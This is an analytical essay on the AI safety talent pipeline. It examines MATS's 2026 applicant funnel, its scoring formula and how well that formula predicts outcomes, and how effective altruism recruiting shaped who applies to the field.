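MATS and BlueDot both report a shortage of people who can work without supervision. The 80,000 Hours list seems to describe a different problem, since it includes chiefs of staff, policy people, Mandarin speakers and Europeans. 80,000 Hours also tells readers that they don't need ten or more years' experience to contribute.

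Some of this is a difference in vocabulary. A chief of staff, who helps a leader run and build an organisation, is an amplifier in MATS's terms. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most in 2024, and Kidd says they still do. Amplifiers can be scarce even when there are many applicants. MATS recently hired only 2 or 3 per cent of applicants for its operations posts, but Kidd considers ordinary operations a separate skill because most operations staff have less research or engineering experience than an amplifier needs.

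Several of the leaders said that one to three years spent building a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, can be enough preparation for a job, but 80,000 Hours explicitly excludes technical research from that statement. It therefore doesn't contradict what MATS found about researchers, and it is little reassurance to the mathematics graduate if she wants a research post.

The mix of respondents probably explains most of the rest. MATS interviewed mainly technical organisations, whereas a good share of 80,000 Hours' 38 respondents probably worked on policy. 80,000 Hours doesn't say whom it surveyed, but the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, ranked second among the programmes respondents recommended, after BlueDot's courses. The list also included fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Mandarin and European citizenship are much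 more useful in policy than in running experiments, and some government posts are open only to citizens.

In later interviews, the answer depended heavily on who was asked. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) drew mostly on interviews with organisations that do governance work or help the field grow. The interviews were about generalists, meaning people in operations, management and organisation-building. A participant who matches candidates to jobs said that about half of the roles were close to operations. The leader of a small, established research organisation didn't count such hiring among their main problems, having filled the latest vacancy through a referral.

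Employers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours asked which profiles were hardest to find. A lab might want 20 more iterators, hire them steadily through the year and still name the one Mandarin-speaking analyst it has failed to find. Readers could learn almost nothing from that answer about how many jobs exist for Mandarin speakers. MATS asked more broadly about needs and constraints, which makes employers more likely to mention shortages that affect the whole organisation.

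BlueDot Impact has emphasised both kinds of shortage. Its post on hiring needs stresses people who can lead work independently, including engineers and researchers. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, its announcement for an online event, calls generalists the field's biggest bottleneck and cites two recent analyses in which research roles attract dozens of qualified applicants while other roles often attract only a few. BlueDot has reason to make the subject of its event sound urgent. Its two statements are compatible if employers want generalists who can also lead.

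The employers disagree more seriously about how much an experienced outsider has to learn. Several participants in the 2026 generalist interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. A reader who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this, thinking that newcomers easily mistake a short summary of the field's competing views for an understanding of them, and so make poor strategic decisions. Employers could fill many management posts from other industries fairly soon if the participants are right, but otherwise they will have to wait for people who have both kinds of experience.

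By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had moved closer to MATS's view and was asking for research managers, executives who had run teams of more than 30 people, and mid-career professionals who could oversee the output of AI systems. It said Kidd's account matched what it was hearing from other leaders. But Zurek warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that much of the published evidence on hiring comes from Kidd and MATS, so this agreement adds less than a new survey by 80,000 Hours would have. The 2025 survey is still valuable because 38 leaders answered it themselves.

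## Who applied to the MATS fellowship in 2026

Employers describe applicants from memory, and usually only the ones who applied to them. MATS has records of a much larger group. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, which had room for about 120. MATS planned for about 600 of them to reach the last stage, where mentors choose their fellows, but its records show that 804 did. Of those, 126 received offers.

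These numbers come from MATS (2026), an overview of 31 analyses of the fellowship's selection process, dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author and is hosted separately from MATS's own site. An AI model probably wrote much of it, since the notes mention "project memory" and a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. But the analyses draw on application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider wouldn't have. It is most likely a working document that someone at MATS produced to plan the next round, and MATS may not endorse every figure in it.

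MATS's own website confirms only the broad figures. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of them, which is consistent with 126 offers from 2,203 applications. The finer detail comes from the unsigned analysis, where the commentary contradicts the tables in several places. The tables are safer to rely on, because they presumably came from running code on the records, while nobody seems to have checked the commentary.

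### From application to offer

Applications were open from 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, and MATS expected most people to finish the form in one or two hours. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then removed the approximately 10 per cent of applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

The second stage was much more selective. A language model graded each remaining applicant's materials against written criteria, which removed 1,187 people, or 60 per cent of those still in. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of the application with a language model unless a particular test allows it. In the third stage, the remaining applicants applied to individual "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The streams assessed 519 people further, usually through a work test or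 an interview, and ranked 189 as people they wanted. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

Most rejected applicants therefore never reached the stage where mentors choose applicants. Until 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks the numbers down by track:

| Track | Applied | Passed first stage | Reached last stage | Ranked by a stream | Offered a place |
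|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 1,991 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

The track counts add up to far more than the total because applicants chose 1.6 tracks on average. The 36 offers in the theory row went to people who had ticked theory, but some of them may have ticked empirical too and joined an empirical project. The number of empirical applicants in the last stage is also uncertain, since it is 791 in another analysis.

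Three-quarters of the applicants ticked the empirical track, so most of them at least hoped to do the kind of work that technical employers hire for. Ticking a box takes no skill, though, so it is weak evidence of ability.

Policy and governance applicants passed the second stage slightly more often than empirical applicants, but the streams then ranked only about 15 per cent of those who reached them, compared with 23 per cent in the empirical track and 33 per cent in theory. Applicants interested in computing infrastructure did worse than empirical applicants at every stage, contrary to the commentary. The commentary is also wrong about the second-largest track, which is theory.

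The 5.7 per cent acceptance rate may understate how many applicants were good enough, because the number of places was fixed in advance. Mentors wanted 50 per cent more people than received offers. They may have wanted even more than their rankings show, since a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank 20.

A rejection isn't necessarily final, either. About a quarter of applicants had applied before, and according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers. Some had presumably gained experience since. But people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so the difference doesn't show how much an average rejected applicant would gain from reapplying.

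### The pool over five cohorts

The summer 2026 programme was MATS's tenth cohort. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* compares it with the four before it:

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
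| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

(The 2,210 includes seven people who appear twice.)

The recorded drop in doctorates from 28 to 8 per cent between the last two cohorts is almost certainly not real. The tenth cohort's shares add up to only 75 per cent because the table leaves out applicants whose education level is blank. If all of them had doctorates, the doctoral share would be about 33 per cent, higher than in any earlier cohort. MATS had shortened its form that year, and the blanks may be answers that no longer fitted the old categories, but this is a guess.

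The earlier cohorts are more informative. From the sixth to the ninth, the doctoral share rose steadily and the bachelor's share fell, so applicants' formal qualifications were rising. The commentary again describes the opposite trend. The comparison covers only the level of education, not the subject, so it can't show how many applicants came from mathematics, physics or philosophy.

The number of applicants may also have grown less than it appears. When MATS invited applications for the ninth cohort, it said the previous one had 98 researchers. That is 6.7 per cent of the 1,454 completed applications, near the top of the range on its website. The bottom of that range, 4 per cent, would imply about 2,450 applicants, which makes sense only if MATS sometimes also counts people who completed only a first form. In 2026 the first form was short, and MATS counted everyone who finished it. Some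 of the increase from about 1,300 to 2,200 could therefore come from an easier form.

### How the formula scores an applicant

For the empirical track, the second stage turned each application into a single score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average:

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

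Relevance depends on how closely the applicant's research experience matches the streams she is interested in. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one.

Two imaginary applicants show how this works: a mathematician with an outstanding research record in a distant field, and a machine-learning engineer with a decent record in a directly relevant one. Their scores are invented and run from 0 to 10 for convenience, whereas MATS's real totals run from 0 to 4.

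| | Mathematician | Machine-learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | 9 × 0.60 = 5.4 | 6 × 1.0 = 6.0 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 3 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 6 |
| Technical execution | 1.5 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.7 | 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 8.1 |
| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 2.70 + 1.65 + 1.05 = 5.4 | 3.00 + 2.84 + 1.05 = 6.9 |

The engineer scores comfortably higher than the mathematician, although the mathematician is the better researcher. The mathematician's perfect mathematics score adds only 0.7 points to her total, because mathematics is a fifth of technical execution, which is about a third of the total score.

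The relevance discount lowers her total the most. Without it, her research would contribute 4.5 points instead of 2.7, and her total would be 7.2, ahead of the engineer. With the discount, taking a course such as ARENA and raising both engineering scores to 6 would bring her total only to 6.1. Under this formula, research close to a stream's topic can add more points than a course, though a first project in a new field is unlikely to earn a 9.

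MATS is more encouraging to her in its public invitations. In January 2026 it called earlier machine-learning experience helpful but not required, and in its call for the winter 2027 programme it welcomes "technical researchers without prior ML experience" who show strong reasoning and research potential. This is technically consistent with the formula, because machine-learning engineering makes up only 17.5 per cent of the score. But the invitations don't mention the discount for distant research, which can lower a score by up to 20 per cent.

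She could also apply for theory, where this formula doesn't hold. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, asked applicants to its summer stream for a strong mathematical background. Another summer stream, in agent foundations, described an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill.

### Does the formula predict whom mentors want?

The weights were chosen by judgement, not fitted to data. A simple way to check them against mentors' choices is to repeatedly pick two applicants at random, one whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, and see how often the ranked applicant has the higher score. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

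MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* puts the figure at 82 per cent for the whole empirical pool. This overstates how well the composite score predicts rankings, because most applicants with low scores never reached a stream, so hardly any stream could have ranked them, however good they were. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the figure is 68 per cent, which is useful but fairly modest.

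The exact weights seem to matter little. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares the official formula with two alternatives, using 480 last-stage applicants with complete scores. Weighting all five skills equally did as well as the official formula, at about 67 per cent. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices reached 71 per cent, but the difference could easily be chance.

The fitted weights are still surprising, because machine-learning engineering gets zero. Mathematics gets 23 per cent, more than three times its official weight, perhaps partly because interpretability mentors value it highly. Nearly everyone in this comparison had already passed a screen that rewarded machine-learning skill, so anyone who got through with a low score for it must usually have been strong in something else. The zero weight therefore doesn't show that mentors don't care about machine-learning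 skill.

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports what happened to people who reached the mentors despite failing the screen. Fourteen of them advanced because they did exceptionally well on a coding test, and streams ranked five of those. MATS compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom were ranked by a stream. The comparison is poor because those 14 had average scores close to zero, so they are very unlikely to have advanced on the empirical formula. Five out of 14 is still a higher rate than the 19 per cent for the last stage as a whole, but with so few people the difference could be luck.

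Another 14 applicants who failed the screen were trainees of Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and runs his own selection alongside MATS's. Streams ranked eight of them, about the same proportion as among his trainees who passed. Nanda may well have ranked most of the eight himself, so this doesn't prove that the formula was wrong about them, but it does show that an experienced supervisor wanted people the formula rejected. He asks applicants to do a research task that takes about 12 hours. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he explains that this lets him find the best applicants and "not just those who look good on paper".

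### Does it predict how fellows perform?

Being selected for the fellowship doesn't show that someone does good research. The 2026 fellows hadn't started work when the analysis appeared, so nobody could compare their scores with their performance. Earlier cohorts offer some evidence, but they went through a different selection process.

The best-known result concerns the coding test, a commercial test from CodeSignal. It predicted admission in each of cohorts 7, 8 and 9. A random admitted applicant had a higher score than a random rejected one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Mentors later rated the fellows on their knowledge of the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of -0.11, -0.18 and +0.02 between test scores and average ratings, where zero means no relationship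 and 1 a perfect one. Each figure is based on 57 to 71 fellows and could easily be off by 0.2.

The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, experience and, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. Together these explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34 per cent in cohort 8 and 26 per cent in cohort 9. The commentary repeatedly gives the figure as less than 25 per cent, which is true only of cohort 7.

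Even the correct figures overstate the models' predictive power. A statistical model always explains some of the variation in the data used to fit it, even if its inputs are random numbers. The description of the cohort 7 model suggests that it used five inputs for 57 fellows. Five random inputs would explain about 9 per cent of the variation on average, so the 8 per cent for that cohort is no evidence of predictive power. The models for the other two cohorts had nine inputs, and random numbers would explain about 14 and 17 per cent. Those models' inputs probably do predict some of the variation, but much less than a third.

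Most of the predictive power seems to come from the reviewers' scores. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four reviewer scores explained 16 to 18 per cent of the variation in ratings, while a simplified version of the 2026 automated method explained 5 or 6 per cent. MATS acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the new method because nobody reran the full scoring on the old applications. But this also means that MATS had a language model make the largest cut in the selection process without published evidence that its scores predict performance.

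Having published before was the most consistent sign of later success. It helped predict mentors' ratings and, according to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, whether fellows went on to publish. The second finding is not very surprising, since applicants who have published already know how and may have more papers under way.

### Why admitted applicants make tests look useless

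MATS can rate only the people it admits, which distorts all these comparisons. The simplest problem is that admitted people are similar to each other. If they all code well, the small differences in their coding skill can't explain much of the difference in their performance, even if coding is essential to the work.

A useful test can also look useless among admitted fellows if a strong score in one area can make up for a weak one in another. For example, a programme might add together a coding score and a research score, each out of 10, and admit anyone with at least 14. An applicant with 10 for coding would need 4 for research, while an applicant with 5 for coding would need 9. If both skills matter equally, two fellows with these scores will do about equally well. Anyone who looked only at the fellows would find that coding scores didn't predict performance, and might drop the coding test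 even though it had helped to select them.

Huber, Cohen and Staub use basketball as an example in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (2022). Height obviously helps, but they found no significant link between height and success among 540 players in the top American league in 2018, although the players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3. Short players had got into the league only by being exceptional at everything else. The psychologists then simulated ten million university applicants and found that when admissions staff rely on a useless test, its scores correlate negatively with success among those admitted. They conclude that the lack of a negative correlation is evidence in a test's favour.

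The MATS data offer weak evidence of this trade-off. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts, with correlations of -0.29, -0.33 and -0.14. MATS may have accepted excellent programmers who showed less concern about AI risk, and very committed applicants who were weaker at coding.

This weakens the overview's advice to drop the coding test because it "predicts admission but not performance". The test might be useless, or it might predict performance fairly well but appear not to because of how applicants were selected. Huber and colleagues' argument isn't enough to conclude that the test works, either. The effect they describe is strong only if the rest of the application predicts success well, which at MATS it apparently doesn't, and two of the three correlations were slightly negative. To find out, MATS would have to admit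 some applicants regardless of their coding scores and see how they did.

The same difficulty affects the one outside check on the 2026 formula. A group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations designed a five-hour research engineering test independently of MATS's criteria and gave it to some last-stage applicants. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between formula score and test result among the 87 people who completed the test. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so even a much better formula might have shown a weak correlation.

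### What the screen measures

The evidence that the 2026 screen works mostly shows that selectors agree with each other. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* counts an applicant as a success if at least one stream ranked her. Mentors saw much of the same evidence that the language model had graded, such as degrees, earlier jobs and publications. If the mentors and the model both overvalue relevant experience, their assessments will agree but be wrong.

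A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to selection than any other kind of reference. Applicants with one also got slightly better ratings later, but most of that difference disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. Such a reference may therefore help well-connected applicants more than their later work justifies.

Mentors' ratings are a better standard than their choices, but not a very precise one. The four ratings, including the one for knowledge of AI safety, mostly rise and fall together, so MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* treats them as a single overall impression. The ratings were also only weakly correlated with separate reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans. If two judgements of the same fellow agree so little, no application form could predict either very well.

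Some parts of the selection are closer to the work itself. In 2026 many streams asked applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. This tested research taste, the quality that employers told MATS they most lacked. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test. Streams ranked 47 per cent of those with the top grade and 12 per cent of those with the lowest. The test predicted the streams' choices about as well as the formula did, and its results barely correlated with the formula's scores, so it seems to measure something the formula misses. But the streams had asked for the test and presumably looked at the results, and nobody yet knows whether high scorers do better research. Another 24 people who took the test were suspected of cheating with AI tools, and their average score was as high as the top group's.

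Mentors want different things from fellows. Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream, told summer applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute one quickly. He may therefore be better served by a fellow with practical skill and ordinary research taste. An employer with nobody to steer a new hire would probably choose differently, so a screen that suited Conmy perfectly could still select people that employer would reject.

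MATS has since changed the process, and says its autumn 2026 programme will have a second stage with standardised assessments of "the skills most predictive of success for certain tracks". If those assessments resemble real research tasks, they should give a mathematician with an unusual background a better chance to show what she can do. However, MATS can learn little from the existing data about which skills best predict success.

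## How effective altruism shaped who applies

MATS's records show who applied in 2026, but not how they learned that AI safety was a possible career. Many probably learned through effective altruism, which took the risks from AI seriously well before most companies and governments did and had money to spend on them. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), the founders of Coefficient Giving and many of its early employees sympathised with the movement, which helped put the funder years ahead of others on AI safety. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare.

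Effective altruists designed their outreach to find people who would change their careers or donations if they heard a good enough argument, rather than people with particular expertise, such as machine-learning engineers.

### The recruiting channels

The best figures come from a regular survey of effective altruists. One round was *EA Survey 2020*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on the movement's causes. The 2024 round had 2,078 respondents, who could choose only one place where they had first heard of effective altruism, but any number of things that had been important in getting them involved.

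| Channel | First heard of the movement there | Important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 18% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours | 16% | 59% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a blog | 8% | 25% |
| Local and university groups | about 8% | 31% |
| LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI | under 10% | about 20% |

Another 13 per cent first came across the movement in another book, article or blog post. Among those who gave details, about a third named Peter Singer and a fifth named William MacAskill, both moral philosophers. This kind of writing reaches people who enjoy long abstract arguments, and the blogs reach men more than women. Men were about three times as likely as women to have found the movement through the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forums used to matter more, with LessWrong introducing 39 per cent of respondents in 2014. The mathematics graduate is the sort of person these channels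 would reach.

80,000 Hours reaches people who are choosing a career or thinking of leaving one. It introduced 3 to 5 per cent of respondents a decade ago and a quarter of the most recent recruits. Its *Coaching Applications Analysis*, an undated page from its early years, reports that 73 per cent of applicants for its career coaching were in their twenties and 24 per cent came from student groups at Oxford and Cambridge.

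University groups often reach students at famous universities. Nearly 30 per cent of the 2024 respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The groups' organisers may also become applicants. Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that most organisers of university AI safety groups want to become researchers, since they usually study computer science or a related subject and technical jobs pay better.

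Conferences mostly reach people who are already involved in the movement. A quarter of the most engaged respondents said that EA Global, the movement's main conference series, was important in getting them involved, compared with 3 per cent of the less engaged. Online introductory courses can reach people who have no group nearby. Only 12 per cent of non-White respondents credited the movement's own online course, but this was twice the share of White respondents who did.

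Just under half of the people who described their first contact with effective altruism hadn't encountered any outreach. Many of them had heard about the movement from a friend or relative. Word of mouth is cheap and seems to produce committed members, but students who spread the word mostly reach other students.

All these figures describe how people entered effective altruism, and many of those people never get involved in AI safety. There is much less direct evidence about how people enter AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports a lot of AI safety work, once made a rough count of how about 200 applicants had heard of the fund. Between 50 and 60 per cent had heard of it through the effective altruism community, 10 to 15 per cent through fellowships such as MATS, and fewer than 5 per cent through online searches. But the fund is part of the effective altruism movement,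 so its applicants are not a representative sample of the field.

### Effective altruists' ages, subjects and jobs

The effective altruism movement now has more workers than students. In 2024, 57 per cent of survey respondents had full-time jobs and 23 per cent were studying, some of them alongside work. The median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. People had typically joined at 24, and recent recruits were a few years older on average than early ones. The movement therefore reaches many people in their first years of work but few in mid-career. In the 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 82 per cent of respondents were 34 or younger.

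In the 2019 round of the survey, between 60 and 70 per cent of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects, while philosophy had dropped from third place to fifth and been overtaken by economics. So a shortage of technical graduates can't explain why the movement sends employers so few experienced machine-learning researchers. A more plausible explanation is that too few of these graduates have since spent five years training models.

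The 2020 survey found about the same number of non-students in each of six occupational groups: company employees who planned to donate much of their salary, company employees without such a plan, and people working in effective altruism non-profits, other non-profits, government, and think tanks or advocacy. Company employees made up only two of the six groups. Machine-learning practitioners as a whole are presumably much more likely to work in companies, but a proper comparison would require asking them the same questions.

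The MATS records give a rough indication of how many applicants had worked in the AI industry. Each applicant for summer 2026 could name two referees, and an AI model sorted these by employer. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* counts 772 applicants, or 35 per cent, with a referee in academic AI or machine learning, and 324, or 15 per cent, with one in the AI industry. A referee in industry suggests that the applicant has worked there, if only as an intern, so experienced practitioners were probably a small part of the pool. Mentors ranked 10 per cent of applicants with an industry referee as people they wanted, compared with 9 per cent of all applicants, so people from the industry seem to have had no great disadvantage.

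### How a small group can supply most of the applicants

An invented example shows how unequal outreach can produce a pool like this. Suppose there are 5,000 suitable students and 20,000 suitable practitioners. Outreach reaches 20 per cent of the students, and 4 per cent of those apply. It reaches 1 per cent of the practitioners, and 2 per cent of those apply.

Students: 5,000 × 0.20 × 0.04 = 40 applicants

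Practitioners: 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 4 applicants

The practitioners outnumber the students four to one but send a tenth as many applications. Nearly all of the gap comes from the 19,800 practitioners who never heard about the jobs. Those who did hear were half as likely as students to apply, a fairly small difference. An employer who sees only the 44 applications might well miss this and conclude that practitioners don't care about AI safety.

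With these numbers, outreach would be the thing to change. If it reached practitioners as well as it reaches students, 80 of them would apply. Making the jobs attractive enough to double practitioners' response, without telling any more of them, would raise the number from 4 to 8. (Eighty is optimistic, because the first practitioners to hear about AI safety are probably the ones most interested in it.)

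But the employer would receive the same 4 applications if outreach already reached 20 per cent of practitioners and only one in a thousand of those applied. In that case, more outreach would achieve very little. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to ask practitioners who didn't apply whether they had heard of the jobs.

### Referrals and mission alignment

Familiarity with the community also matters when employers choose whom to hire. The clearest account comes from the 2026 interviews about generalists, but the evidence is slight. The interviewers approached about 20 organisations and count eight interviews, including one written response and a second conversation with one participant. Few participants came from technical organisations. The interviewers are also self-funded generalists trying to enter the field, and they say this inclines them to see a barrier.

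Four participants said they mostly hired through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. They hired people they already knew or had met at a conference, or people a departing employee suggested. Some had tried open hiring rounds but got few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough. Language models have made open rounds even less useful, because anyone can now send a polished application with almost no effort, so strong candidates whom nobody in the field knows have fewer ways to stand out.

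Referrals can multiply the effect of unequal outreach. Suppose an employer in the invented example interviews half of the applicants who come with a recommendation and a tenth of the rest. Half of the 40 students have a recommendation from someone they know in the field, and none of the 4 practitioners do. On average, the employer will interview 12 students and 0.4 practitioners. Students outnumber practitioners ten to one among applicants and thirty to one among interviewees, even though the employer didn't reject anyone for having a practitioner's background.

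The actual effect at MATS was smaller. Only 250 of its 2,203 applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation. MATS reports that streams ranked 19.6 per cent of these, compared with 7.2 per cent of everyone else. This comparison overstates the advantage of having such a referee, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded referee, most of whom had probably dropped out early. Excluding them raises the 7.2 per cent to about 9. Among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, having such a referee predicted whom a stream would rank barely better than chance.

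Many employers also want mission alignment. Some participants in the generalist interviews put it first, because a new employee can learn about the field on the job but an employer can't easily fix a lack of commitment. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds the practical reason that some roles require a detailed picture of the field and its priorities. An accountant or lawyer can do good work without knowing much about AI safety, but a programme manager may have to decide which newcomers to train, and somebody advising donors has to judge which organisations do the most good.

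The reader who doubted that outsiders could learn the field within weeks was thinking partly about promotion. An employer that hires someone who doesn't understand the field's strategy must either keep her out of senior posts, which is awkward, or let her make decisions she isn't equipped for. Many teams are also short of people to supervise newcomers, so they have to trust a recruit's own sense of what matters.

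Other participants put professional skill first. They argued that anyone who applies for an AI safety job at current salaries has already shown that they care. That is plausible for a small non-profit, but much less so for a frontier lab, where the pay alone might attract a researcher. A lab that cares about applicants' motives therefore has good reason to ask about them.

Concern about AI risk is hard to measure and easy to confuse with knowing how the community talks about it. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the 2026 MATS application asked people to rank the risks from AI, and that MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. A researcher who worries deeply about AI-assisted cyberattacks could score poorly because she put the risks in an unusual order, while someone who had read the right blog posts could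 score well without caring at all. The overview of the MATS analyses calls the score a cheap and effective screen, but only in the sense that it helped predict whom the streams would rank. It doesn't show that high scorers were more sincere. According to the same overview, a checklist of the AI safety courses and programmes applicants had attended was probably of little use.

Employers filling senior operations posts usually want both experience and mission alignment, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that they mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". An employer that insists on mission alignment will therefore have to choose among younger people.

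### The charge of insularity

People in AI safety have complained about the field's insularity for some time. When FAR.AI asked interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, the answers varied a great deal. The most common included excessive insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and putting people off with strange or extreme views.

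A reader of the generalist interviews was much harsher, calling a strong preference for insiders the tribalism of an immature field whose organisations often can't define what they need and so write poor job requirements. The reader also suggested that talented people might have sensible reasons to stay away, such as the field's dependence on donations, its demand for complete mission alignment and the risk to their reputation from some of the community's more volatile members. The reader thought even the interviews were inward-looking, because the interviewers hadn't asked anyone in an established industry how it solved its hiring problems.

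The interviewers replied that they had called the field "maturing" to describe a process, not to claim that it had finished. They accepted the suggestion to look at other fields, and admitted that they didn't yet have the data to tell whether AI safety was a young field still getting established or one that was stuck.

Their own material gives the critic some support. At one organisation, people without an operations background were running operations and making mistakes that others had to correct. Another had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person picked up the necessary background within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. The participant who had done the most hiring said the best sign of a good operations recruit was experience in the non-profit sector, not in AI safety. These are single cases, and an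 employer who had made a disastrous outside hire might not have mentioned it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has every reason to value insiders, but its *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* mentions an earlier finding that involvement in the movement was of limited use in predicting who would succeed in a hiring round. For the engineering post, 45 of 48 candidates passed the screening interview, but only 8 of 35 passed a trial task. In the generalist interviews, most participants relied on work tests to choose operations staff, whatever they thought about mission alignment. A good test lets outsiders show their ability without knowing anybody, but it can help only those who apply.

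### Other explanations for the same pattern

Effective altruism may not be the main reason applicants are young. Perhaps any new field attracts young people, since nobody can have spent twenty years in a profession that barely existed ten years ago. If so, applicants should get older as the field does. The median age of effective altruists has risen by six years in a decade, though partly because the same people have aged. The share of MATS applicants with doctorates was also rising until at least the ninth cohort. Both trends fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the movement had started to reach older people.

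Students are also freer to move. A 12-week fellowship, perhaps in another country, suits someone between degrees much better than someone who would have to quit a job. Fewer practitioners would therefore apply even if all of them had heard of the fellowship. Schons and colleagues offered paid work to outside companies, and the response suggests that a direct approach can succeed. But nobody at those companies would have had to leave a job or move, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

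Pay probably deters some practitioners from non-profits and government, but it can't be a general explanation when frontier labs offer their safety researchers the salaries that they do. (Practitioners have other reasons for not applying, including doubts about the field's arguments.)

The survey may also exaggerate the importance of the movement's channels, because it recruits respondents through them. In 2024, 18.5 per cent of respondents found the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent, and the share who called 80,000 Hours important from 59 to 53 per cent. These differences are modest, but a more serious problem is that a survey of effective altruists leaves out everyone who reached AI safety by another route.

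AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers separately, reaching about 375 people in all (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, 2024). The two sets of respondents differed so much in how involved they said they were in alignment work that the company believed it had reached two distinct groups. Effective altruists in general are therefore a poor stand-in for people who work on AI safety.

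Without effective altruism, practitioners might not have filled the places that students took. For years few others were recruiting for the field, so there might have been hardly any applicants or jobs. The movement's influence is clearest in the field's early years and in operations hiring. For technical research in 2026, unequal outreach very likely explains part of the shortage of experienced applicants, but the data can't show whether it explains most of it.

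### Is the movement's share falling?

Participants in the generalist interviews said that employers used to treat a fellowship linked to effective altruism as a sign of a candidate's values and basic knowledge. That credential is less dependable now, as AI safety develops its own identity, and nothing has fully replaced it. Candidates who care about AI risk but learned about it outside effective altruism may eventually benefit, but for now employers don't agree on what to look for.

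Recruiters are also advertising more widely. MATS posted its call for summer 2026 on a mailing list for computational linguists, many of whom work with language models. It also posted the call on the effective altruists' forum, saying that it welcomed "talented applicants that traditional pipelines may overlook". Yet MATS still recommends 80,000 Hours' career guide, podcast and job board on its advice page for applicants, along with an opportunities board for effective altruists. Someone who finds MATS through the linguistics list may well become familiar with effective altruism before applying.

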